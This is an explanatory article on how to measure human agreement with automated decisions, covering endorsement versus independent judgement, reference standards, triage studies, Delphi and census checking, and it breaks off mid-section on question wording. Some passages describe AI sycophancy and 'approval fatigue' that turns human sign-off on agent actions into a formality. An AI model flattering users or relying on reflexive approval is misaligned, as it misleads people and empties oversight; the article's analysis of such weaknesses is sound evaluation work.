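# Human agreement with automated decisions: how to measure it and what it shows about safety

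## What an agreement rate measures

Automated systems recommend or make decisions about which patients need urgent care, which borrowers should get a loan and which commands a computer should run. The people who build, buy or regulate these systems often test them by asking other people whether they agree with the decisions. A rater is anyone who judges a case or an automated decision about it. The agreement rate is the share of automated decisions that raters match, endorse or approve. People often treat a high rate as evidence that a system is good or safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the raters did.

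A man of 58 reports in a clinic's app that his chest feels tight when he climbs stairs, and the software recommends that he see a doctor within two days. A researcher could ask a nurse to read his answers, without seeing the recommendation, and choose a level of urgency. If the nurse's choice matches the software's, that is independent agreement. The researcher could instead show the nurse the recommendation and ask whether it is right or acceptable, and a yes would be endorsement. Or the clinic could hold the recommendation until the nurse clicks to release it. The click is approval, which means permission for the decision to take effect. It may look like an opinion in the clinic's records, even though nobody asked the nurse for one.

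### Why the numbers differ

Independent agreement is usually the hardest to get, because the person and the system have to give the same answer. If the nurse picks "tomorrow" and the software picks "within two days", the researcher records a disagreement, even though the nurse might have accepted two days if asked. Under endorsement, that acceptance would count as agreement, but the rater sees the system's answer first, which changes their judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on how people supervise AI agents, describes this as anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

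Agreement rates for the same urgent-care visits can differ widely depending on how agreement is defined. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 video visits to a virtual clinic where K Health's software suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. They counted a match only if the treating doctor and the software agreed on all of these, which happened in 56.8% of visits. Other physicians then graded the recommendations, and rated the software's advice "optimal" in 77.1% of visits and "reasonable" in another 9.1%. The same visits could therefore be used to report that doctors agree with this software 57%, 77% or 86% of the time.

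None of those figures is a pure example of its kind. The treating doctors could see the software's advice if they scrolled down, and nobody recorded whether they did, so the 57% may include matches that were not independent. The adjudicators knew which advice came from the software. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication.

Approval rates can be even higher. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Part of the gap surely arises because most commands are routine and a plan gives people more to object to. Anthropic also believes that many users approve the command prompts by reflex. It had a reason to favour that interpretation,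 since it published the figures while arguing for an automated check to replace the prompts. The 97% also excludes commands that never produced a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

People may also approve a decision, or let a tool guide it, without believing that the tool is any good. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider software that predicts reoffending particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. How often such judges followed the software would depend a good deal on their incentives.

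Independent agreement is evidence that the system reproduces the raters' judgement, which is valuable if their judgement is good. Endorsement shows that raters who reviewed a decision were willing to support it, or at least found no reason to object. Approval by itself shows only that someone allowed the decision to go ahead.

### Correct, acceptable and safe

Saying that clinicians agree with a system can suggest that its decisions are correct, acceptable to experts, acceptable to the people affected, or safe. A decision can have any one of these properties and lack another.

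A decision is correct when it matches the reference standard, the source a study uses to define the right answer, such as a panel's verdict or the patient's later diagnosis. Software that withholds antibiotics from someone with a viral sore throat is correct by the usual guidelines, but the patient, who came for antibiotics, may find the decision unacceptable.

Experts accept some decisions that they know depart from the standard. The grading scale in the urgent-care study included a "reasonable" level for such decisions, and Zeltzer and colleagues gave the example of treating a sore throat that was probably viral, contrary to guidelines. A study that counts "reasonable" as agreement measures what doctors will tolerate from a colleague, which may be the right thing to measure but is less demanding than correctness.

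The people affected by a recommendation can find it acceptable even when it is wrong or unsafe. A man who hopes that his chest pain is indigestion will welcome advice to wait and see. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a tendency of general-purpose AI systems to give "sycophantic" answers, which follow the user's stated preferences at the expense of the facts. Users can agree with such answers because the errors match what they want to hear. The views of the people affected still matter, because patients know better than any panel whether they can get to a hospital tonight, and a recommendation they cannot follow does them little good.

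A decision can be wrong and still be safe for the person who receives it, because safety depends on the harm a decision does. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, summarises a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot that gives medical guidance. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the chatbot's advice on written cases with urgency levels that three physicians had assigned independently. The chatbot over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent situations, treating them as more urgent than the physicians did, and under-triaged 52% of the true emergencies. Over-triage sends people to the hospital unnecessarily and lengthens the queue there, whereas under-triage can lead to death.

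An agreement rate does not distinguish false alarms from missed emergencies. Suppose two triage systems each match the doctors' decisions on 980 of 1,000 patients, an agreement rate of 98%. One system sends the remaining 20 patients to hospital unnecessarily, while the other tells 20 people who are having heart attacks to stay at home.

A doctor's decision can also be unsafe. In the urgent-care study, adjudicators rated the software's advice potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits, and in 1.8% they rated both the software's advice and the treating doctor's decision potentially harmful. This means the doctor's decision was also potentially harmful in about 8 of the 13 visits where the software's advice was. That is too few visits to support a general rule, but enough to show why a doctor's involvement cannot replace a measurement of harm.

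### Validity

A measure is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is consistent, but it is not a valid measure of weight. Similarly, raters can agree with each other and with the system when all of them are wrong.

*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* compared the urgency levels that ChatGPT gave to emergency patients with those that physicians gave, and reported an "overall accuracy" of 85.61% and a kappa of 0.78. Kappa is a form of chance-corrected agreement, which discounts the matches two raters would produce by luck. Both figures measure agreement with the physicians. They measure accuracy only if the physicians were right, which this comparison cannot establish. The distinction matters for individual patients. Among those whom the physicians put at the second most urgent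 level, ChatGPT put 9.7% one level lower. These patients faced a dangerous delay if the physicians' levels were correct, but ChatGPT may have been right if the physicians were being cautious.

Researchers can check agreement with experts against a second measure. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, set out to compare their system's urgency levels with both expert consensus and how severe the cases proved to be, judged by outcomes.

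Tests of AI models can have the same problem as surveys of people. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, do not accurately measure the capabilities they are meant to assess. In both cases, validity depends on the claim as well as the number. Anthropic's 97% is a valid measure of how often users approve a command prompt, but not of the share of commands that users examined and found safe.

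### Measurement and safeguard

When researchers collect ratings to learn about a system, agreement is a measurement, and it is good if it describes the system accurately. Agreement is a safeguard when an organisation has a person check the system's decisions so that they can stop mistakes before they take effect. A good safeguard stops the wrong decisions and lets the right ones through.

If a system makes 1,000 decisions, 30 of them wrong, and a reviewer approves 970, the agreement rate is 97% whether the reviewer rejected all 30 errors or rejected 30 correct decisions and approved every error. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 would have a 100% agreement rate and catch no errors. Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches requires knowing which decisions were wrong. One method is to place known wrong decisions, called seeded errors, among the real ones and count how many the reviewer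 rejects.

Regulation already relies on human review as a safeguard. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes when the US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate advisory software as a medical device. Among other conditions, the developer must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. This condition concerns the software's intended purpose, and a hurried doctor may still accept a recommendation without opening the explanation.

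If that happens routinely, the safeguard offers little protection in practice. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), when human approval is a formality, an AI agent in finance is more autonomous in practice than the policy says. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, identify "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability, because users who get used to confirmation prompts start to approve actions without scrutiny.

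The reviewers may not notice this in themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, distinguish perceived oversight, behavioural oversight and effective oversight. A programmer can feel vigilant, and can scroll, click and run the code, without doing the check that would reveal the fault. Some of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed kept prompting and approving while looking only at whether the final result worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore advises measuring detection, the quality of interventions and recovery, not just whether there is an approval button.

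### Deference, reliance and trust

Deference means adopting the system's answer in place of one's own assessment, whether or not the answer is right. A driver who turns left because that is the satnav's route is deferring. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount contrary information. The driver shows it by following the satnav's route past a "road closed" sign. Jovchevski and colleagues call this automation bias only if contrary evidence, such as the sign, is within reach; otherwise, the driver has simply made a mistake. They call the bias weak if the driver never looks for a sign, and strong if the driver reads it and carries on.

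Over-reliance is accepting a wrong automated decision, as when a writer lets a spell-checker turn a client's surname into a common noun. Under-reliance is rejecting a right one, as when a driver ignores a correct traffic warning. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each from industry. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their benefit.

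Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The two can differ, as they did for the Canadian judges who preferred software they thought unreliable. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. Someone who plans tomorrow's picnic around the weather forecast but pays little attention to the forecast for two weeks ahead has roughly calibrated trust in forecasts.

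Deference can still be reasonable. Few people need to check a calculator's long division by hand, for example. Jovchevski and colleagues allow that deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable time. In such cases, human intervention might make matters worse. A nurse who defers to a triage system with a better record may be doing the best thing for the patient, but the hospital cannot count the nurse's approval as a second opinion, because the nurse has not judged the case independently.

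## Choosing the standard that defines a correct decision

To find out whether triage software gave the man with chest pain the right advice, a researcher has to choose a reference standard. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) uses the term only for the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a given condition. Doctors, laboratories and regulators decide which method that is by opinion and practice, and sometimes they have no consensus.

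### From outcomes to opinions

The strongest standard is usually a later outcome. If the man has a heart attack the next morning, the advice to see a doctor within two days was too slow, even if a panel approved it. To use this standard, the researcher has to wait for outcomes and keep track of the patients. Some outcomes can't be observed because the decision prevents them. A bank cannot learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and a patient sent to hospital may avoid a heart attack because doctors treated him. Luck also affects any single case, so outcomes are more informative over hundreds of decisions than over one.

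An independent test can give an answer sooner, though many decisions have no such test. A blood test, for example, can detect damage to the heart muscle within hours. But tests cost money and some carry risks, so researchers often cannot run them on everyone. The FDA accepts running the reference test on every case where the new method and a cheaper comparison method disagree, plus a random sample of the cases where they agree. Researchers then have to adjust their calculations, because the usual formulas would give biased results.

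A blinded expert panel judges the cases without seeing the system's decisions. This takes several specialists' time for every case, and they can judge only what is in the record. The FDA treats a panel as a way to construct a reference standard when none exists, and recommends creating the standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. Otherwise the panel may adopt criteria that suit the test.

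Existing labels, such as the diagnoses attached to a public collection of X-rays, cost almost nothing. But the researcher may not know who wrote them or how carefully, and the developer may have trained the system on the same collection. A new kind of decision may have no existing labels.

The weakest standard is the raters' own opinion. Researchers can nearly always collect it with a survey, but if a decision counts as correct whenever the raters endorse it, researchers can never find a wrong decision that the raters endorsed.

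This order has exceptions. A panel with full medical notes may be more reliable than a death certificate, which can give the wrong cause of death.

### When the comparison is not a reference standard

Two numbers describe how accurate a yes-or-no test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Calculating either requires knowing who has the condition. If researchers compare a test with a method that falls short of a reference standard, the FDA recommends that they do the same arithmetic but call the results positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement. Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparison method's positives that the new test also calls positive, and negative percent agreement is the share of its negatives that the new test also calls negative.

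The name change matters because the numbers can differ widely. Suppose triage software and a nurse each sort the same 200 callers, and 40 of them turn out to have had an emergency.

| Software | Nurse | Callers | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Urgent | Not urgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Not urgent | Urgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Not urgent | Not urgent | 178 | 22 | 156 |
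| Total | | 200 | 40 | 160 |

The software and the nurse agree on 196 callers, or 98%. Positive percent agreement is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and negative percent agreement is 178 out of 180, or 99%. A researcher without the last two columns could report nothing more. Those columns show that the software flagged only 17 of the 40 emergencies, a sensitivity of 42.5%, and that the nurse did no better. Both told the same 22 people with emergencies that they could wait. Reporting the 90% as "sensitivity" would more than double the share of emergencies the software appears to catch.

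In FDA's own, milder example, two tests agree on 211 of 220 people but are both wrong about seven of those 211, so the new test's positive percent agreement is 90.9% while its sensitivity is 86.3%. Agreement can also understate accuracy, because a new test that is better than the comparison method will often disagree with it. Statistical analysis of the disagreements alone cannot show which of the two is wrong.

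The FDA also discourages reporting overall agreement on its own. It gives the example of two tests that each agree with a comparison method on 96.5% of 572 people, although one picks up 97.6% of the comparison method's positives and the other only 67.8%. Agreement rates also depend on how common the condition is. When the FDA quadruples the number of healthy people in its 220-person example and changes nothing else, overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, but positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an agreement rate from its emergency department will hold on a telephone line where most callers are well.

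Researchers sometimes try to fix a weak comparison by sending only the disagreements to a better judge. For example, an evaluator might ask a senior doctor to review the cases where the software and a junior doctor differed, and then correct the junior doctor's answers. But nobody checks the cases where both were wrong. The FDA calls this discrepant resolution and advises against using it to revise the results. In its example, the procedure raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% but leaves the seven shared errors uncorrected. Replacing the better judge with a coin flip would also raise the figure, because the procedure can only turn disagreements into agreements.

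### One set of decisions, two standards

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same decisions against two standards and reached different conclusions about whether an AI tool had helped. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to say whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Every student did this twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with a classifier, in random order. In the assisted session, the students gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their first answer.

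The researchers deliberately chose 50 images that included some the classifier got wrong, since a tool that is never wrong gives people no chance to reject a mistake. The classifier matched the labels in a public repository on 35 of the images, missed eight cases and raised seven false alarms. The researchers had trained it on other images and labels from the same repository.

Measured against the repository's labels, the students were 60.4% accurate alone and 65.3% accurate with the classifier. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002), and under most interpretations it would have counted as a success for the tool.

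The researchers then had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images without seeing the labels, the classifier's answers or the students' answers. The grades run from 0, for a healthy knee, to 4, and a grade of 1 is too doubtful to count as either arthritis or no arthritis. The three readers graded the images alone first, then met to discuss the ones they disagreed on. They gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1, although the repository had given none of them that grade. On the other 27, the students' accuracy was 78.4% alone and 80.8% with the classifier, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). Both percentages are close to the 77.8% that a student would have scored by answering yes every time, because 21 of the 27 knees had arthritis.

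The full results are too complicated to explain simply as a false benefit created by bad labels. The odds ratio in the table below compares the odds of a correct answer with and without the classifier. A value of 1 means that the classifier made no difference.

| Standard | Images scored | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository | The 23 doubtful images | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
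| Repository | The other 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Panel | The other 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as arthritic | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clearer images, the two standards give almost the same estimate. Most of the change in the main result therefore came from leaving out the 23 doubtful images, where the gain had been largest. Baltay and colleagues think the classifier led students to the repository's answer on the knees that the panel could not classify. The last two rows support this explanation, because the benefit also shrinks when the doubtful images are counted as either healthy or arthritic. The FDA similarly advises calculating a new test's performance with equivocal results counted both ways instead of discarding them.

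Two secondary analyses of the 27 images still found a small improvement that was just significant (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046). The classifier may have helped a little, but the repository's labels made the evidence look much firmer than it was.

Flawed labels can distort the results more if the system has learned from them. Suppose the people who labelled a set of knee X-rays often overlooked early arthritis. A classifier trained on their labels will tend to label similar knees as healthy. If researchers score students against labels from the same source, they will mark a student who accepts the classifier's mistake as correct and one who spots the arthritis as wrong.

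This happened on two of the knee images, which were labeled healthy in the repository and classified as healthy, but which the panel judged arthritic. Students agreed with the classifier 51 times on these images, and those decisions counted as appropriate reliance under the repository's labels but as over-reliance under the panel's. On three other images, the classifier had detected arthritis that was missing from the repository's labels, so 101 decisions to agree with it changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance under the panel's labels. The classifier's output matched the repository's label 61% of the time on the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the repository, compared with 82% on the rest. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that errors shared by the classifier and the repository's labels explained the overall result.

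The measured rate of over-reliance also depended on the standard. It was 15.6% using the repository's labels on all 50 images, and 7.8% using the panel's labels on the 27 images left after the doubtful ones were dropped. About half of the difference came from dropping those images and the rest from changing the labels.

The panel is itself an unreliable standard. Its members' independent grades had a kappa of only 0.181 on the five-grade scale and 0.381 on the yes-or-no question, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After discussion, the panel sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received the same set of individual grades. Its grades were also more severe on average than the repository's, so the two standards may differ in strictness rather than accuracy. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that their conclusions changed with the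 standard, not that the panel was right.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

A better scan might settle the knee readers' disagreement, but people who disagree about whether it is wrong to lie to protect a friend's feelings may already have all the facts. An agreement rate for decisions on moral questions like this needs a different interpretation. Developers and critics of a system called Delphi argued about how to interpret it.

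Delphi is a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021 to predict moral judgements. A user types in an action and gets back a short verdict. The verdict on mowing the lawn late at night is "rude", but it changes to "okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained the model on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements, mostly from crowd workers, and reported "92.1% accuracy vetted by humans" in *Delphi*.

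To get this figure, the researchers asked crowd workers whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible and took the majority view of three people. The figure therefore measures how often people endorsed Delphi's answers, and plausibility is a fairly low bar, since a rater could find both "it's rude" and "it's okay" plausible for the same act. A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi's predictions matched crowd workers' labels at a similar rate, 92.8%.

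The rate also reflects the views of a particular group. Jiang and colleagues describe the people behind the training data as primarily educated, white and American. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean. The test examples also did not cover some of what the public would type. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi soon gave visitors racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi called committing genocide "if it creates jobs" "okay". Three crowd workers would surely have rejected that answer, but a sample of everyday situations is unlikely to include the question.

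The researchers built a harder test from 2,160 questions written by crowd workers and users of an early demonstration. The answer key came largely from Delphi's own answers. The researchers kept the ones that crowd workers approved and corrected the others by hand. The FDA warns against comparing a new test with a standard that incorporates the same test, because the comparison will probably make the new test look better than it is. The scores are consistent with that warning. When software checked the written answers against this key, Delphi scored 82.2% and GPT-3, an older general-purpose language model, scored 68.4%. When people judged each model's answers directly, Delphi's lead was smaller, at 80.6% to 75.8%. The two scoring methods differ in other ways too, so the answer key may not explain all of the change in Delphi's lead.

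Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to treating average opinion as moral correctness. They discuss a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close to the truth. They call it a category error to treat moral questions the same way, because a moral question has no answer that can be checked on a scale. Majorities have supported slavery, and in parts of Europe majorities still hold hostile views of Roma people. A model that predicts the majority's verdict would score well in such places. They also argue that a system which tells people "it's wrong" is giving a moral instruction, even if its developers only meant to describe opinion, and that nobody can debate with it.

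In a later version of their 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that one can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has published people's moral views since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. They argue that Delphi's outputs can be read the same way, and that nobody should use it as a moral authority. They take no side on whether objective moral truth exists. Someone who believes it does could hope that averaging many judgements gets closer to it, while others could treat the average as raw material for building a moral theory.

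The reply works for the 92% figure, which is a reasonable measure of how well Delphi predicts what a certain group of Americans will accept. It works less well for Delphi's answers, because a survey reports what share of people hold a view and Delphi returned "it's wrong" with no share. A user could not tell a unanimous judgement from a two-to-one split. Jiang and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask whether such systems could show how opinion is divided.

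Some studies assess automated decisions without measuring how often people agree with them. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examined which moral theories Delphi's answers fit best. Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every denial as an error. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, and on 0.2% when they used "should have" instead of "have". The researchers acknowledge that some people reject parts of the declaration, but readers can at least see which values the score is based on and dispute them.

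Medical decisions can also contain a question of this kind. Outcomes can show how many people had heart attacks after triage software told them to wait, but not how many unnecessary hospital trips are worth making to prevent one heart attack. Two doctors who agree about the risk may disagree about that trade-off. Researchers can still score the software if someone chooses the trade-off before the study begins and the results state the choice and who made it.

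## Designing the survey: cases, raters, order and wording

After choosing a reference standard, a researcher still has to decide which cases to show people, whom to ask, what they see first and how to word the questions. These choices can change the agreement rate a lot, even when the system stays the same.

### Which cases

A random sample of the system's real decisions gives an estimate of the agreement rate across all of them. But most decisions are easy, so the sample will contain few hard ones. A triage service might handle 10,000 callers a month, of whom 500 have chest pain, trouble breathing or some other symptom that could mean an emergency. A random sample of 200 callers would include about ten of those 500, which is too few to learn how the software treats them. An error that happens once in several thousand decisions would probably not appear in the sample.

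An enriched sample deliberately includes extra hard, rare or high-stakes cases. Suppose the researcher draws 100 callers at random from the 500 with alarming symptoms and another 100 from the remaining 9,500. Doctors agree with the software on 80 of the possible emergencies and 98 of the routine calls. Agreement in the sample is 178 out of 200, or 89%, which underestimates agreement across the service because callers with alarming symptoms make up half the sample but only 5% of all callers. Weighting each group by its share of all callers gives 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 98% = 97.1%. The researcher should report the 80% agreement on possible emergencies alongside the 97.1%, because these callers are the most likely to die from a bad decision.

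This correction requires knowing how large each group is and choosing cases at random within it. Some studies do neither, for good reasons. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It used only ten patients with meningitis, all difficult to diagnose. The ten had to include at least one case each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. The researchers thought that ten consecutive patients might have been too alike to test either the program or the doctors properly. Cases chosen this way are fine for comparing a program with doctors who treat the same patients, but they can't show how often the program's advice would be acceptable in an ordinary month.

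The physician who picked the ten patients did not know MYCIN's methods or what information about meningitis it had been given. This precaution is easy and worth copying, because someone who knows a system's weaknesses can unintentionally avoid cases that would expose them.

### Whom to ask

The choice of raters should follow from the claim that the researcher wants to make, because a survey of one group can't replace a survey of another. In the case of the 58-year-old man whose chest feels tight on the stairs, a cardiologist can estimate how likely he is to have a heart attack this week. The nurse who uses the software knows whether its advice arrives in time to be useful. The man knows how much he would mind a wasted trip. Members of the public, who may pay for the service, can say how many wasted trips they would fund to prevent one death.

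Raters also need enough knowledge to notice the errors that matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

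People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the accounting rules, even though every screen displayed the rules. One table's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it. A company that surveyed these raters would get useful evidence about whether its software makes typing mistakes, but very little about whether the software applies the accounting rules correctly.

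Raters' attitudes to AI matter too, even on a task with right answers. Beck and colleagues measured some participants' views of AI and automation with six questions a week before the task. People with more favourable views missed more of the errors and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did.

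This part of the study could not randomise people's attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. The pattern held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. A bigger weakness is that only 1,230 of the 2,784 people had answered the attitude questions. The rest performed about as well as those with favourable views, which suggests that an ordinary online sample may be rather lenient towards AI. A developer's own staff may be lenient too. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably view AI favourably and may therefore overlook errors when evaluating their own systems. They recommend measuring attitudes beforehand and recruiting people with a mixture of views.

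Paying people to be careful is less certain to help. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no consistent difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best.

### Checking an answer or giving one

A survey that shows raters an AI's decision and asks whether they endorse it is a form of dependent verification. Statistical offices faced the problem of human checkers long before AI. To count how many people work in each industry, census staff assign a code number to each written answer, and other staff check the codes. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's number and decides whether it is right. In independent verification, another person codes the same answer without seeing the first number, and the office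 compares the two.

Checkers who see the original answer miss many errors. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes a 1967 study of this kind of checking, called dependent verification, in Sweden's 1965 census. Three skilled coders independently recoded a sample of the forms, and the researchers treated the majority's code as correct. In one part of the sample, the original coders had made 19 errors in 1,147 answers about people's relationship to the head of their household, which is easy to code. Checking cut these to 9, a reduction of 53%. Industry was much harder to code, with 80 errors in 548 answers, and checking cut these to 53, a reduction of only 34%.

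Lyberg warns that these figures probably make the checkers look worse than they were, because a code counted as an error even if one of the three skilled coders had also chosen it. Still, the office's rule of thumb was that checkers leave about half the wrong codes unchanged. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) likewise report that checkers miss at least half of coding errors. In another of their experiments, people who checked a list of housing units added only 81% of the homes missing from it.

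Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Raters who see its answers accept all 900 correct decisions and half of the wrong ones. The endorsement rate is then 95%, although the system is right 90% of the time. If the system made only 50 errors and raters still accepted half of them, endorsement would rise by only 2.5 percentage points, to 97.5%, even though the number of errors had halved.

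Lyberg also gives an example in which fewer errors remain when the weaker coders do the checking. One group of coders makes errors in 10% of cases and another in 20%, and checkers from either group catch half of the errors in the work they review. Offices usually have the better group check the weaker group's work, which leaves an error rate of 10%. If the better group did the original coding and the weaker group checked it, the error rate would be only 5%. Managers resisted this arrangement when planners suggested it for the 1965 and 1970 censuses. If reviewers of AI behave in the same way, a hospital would gain more from software that makes fewer mistakes than from having a more senior person approve its output.

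Independent verification finds more errors, but it costs more and takes longer. The American and Swedish censuses of 1970 saved money by having two people code each answer and calling in a third only when they disagreed. This method misses mistakes that the first two coders share. Lyberg describes a test in which an expert reviewed occupation codes that a majority had agreed on and judged 0.7% to 1.8% of them wrong. Two careless coders can also outvote a careful one. For example, if the manual says to change code 111 to 123 in some cases, and only the careful coder has read that far, the office will record the careful coder's answer as the error.

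Seeing the same suggestion can also make raters agree more with each other. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark where events began and ended in ambiguous, surveillance-style videos and say whether each event was normal. With an AI's suggestions on the screen, people worked 23% faster and their answers were more consistent. The researchers had no independent right answers, so they couldn't tell whether the suggestions removed pointless variation in where people placed the boundaries or led everyone to make the same mistakes. Agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that a decision is right if they all saw that decision before answering.

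### The order of the cases

The simplest way to get both kinds of answer is to ask each rater to decide the case first, and to reveal the system's decision only after saving the rater's answer. The reverse order does not work because a rater can't forget the system's decision.

The same problem arises when researchers compare people's work with and without the system. Gutiérrez and colleagues gave each person five videos with suggestions and five different ones without, and balanced the order across people. Researchers can also leave a long gap between sessions. Lyberg and his colleagues waited three weeks before giving coders the same material again to see how often they would contradict themselves.

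Each rater should also see the cases in a different random order, because attention changes during a survey. If every rater saw the hardest case last, the result for that case would partly reflect boredom. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others.

Early cases could also affect raters' opinion of the system. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the AI's first three figures all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This difference had no measurable effect on how people handled the next seven. The result is mildly reassuring for anyone using an enriched sample, where raters see more errors than they would at work, but people might become more suspicious over a hundred tables than they did over the ten in this study.

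### Showing the system's reasons

Many AI systems can explain their decisions, and a researcher may want raters to read the explanation before judging the decision. Raters should give their own answer before they see the explanation, for the same reason that they should give it before they see the decision.

Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *DyMT-ESB*, measured agreement before and after raters saw an explanation. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label chatbot replies as socially biased or unbiased. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 125 replies from 25 conversations, following written guidelines and without seeing one another's answers. Each researcher then returned only to the replies where their own label differed from the model's, read the model's label and reasons, and judged whether the label was acceptable.

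| Raters' majority compared with the model | Phase 1: independent labels | Phase 2: after reading the model's reasons on disputed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 79% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Gwet's AC1, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The majority and the model disagreed on about 26 out of 125 replies in the first phase and about 4 in the second.

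The change may have occurred because the model noticed things that the raters missed, or because the raters gave in to a plausible argument. The raters were also answering an easier question, since a person can find a label acceptable without thinking it the best one. The figures can't separate these explanations. The second phase also has the flaw of discrepant resolution, since nobody rechecked the replies on which the raters had agreed with the model.

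Hida and colleagues rightly use the first-phase labels to assess the model. They warn that the second phase, which produced the 97% figure, is not an independent measure of agreement.

A better test of explanations would show them for a random sample of all the cases, including some where the rater had agreed with the system and some where the system was wrong. The researcher could then count how often an explanation moved raters towards the right answer and how often away from it. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Spitzer and others in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

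### How to word the question

"Do you agree that this man should see a doctor within two days?" is a poor survey question because some people tend to say yes to any statement a survey gives them, a tendency called acquiescence. They may be polite or tired, or may assume that the researcher would not have suggested something silly.

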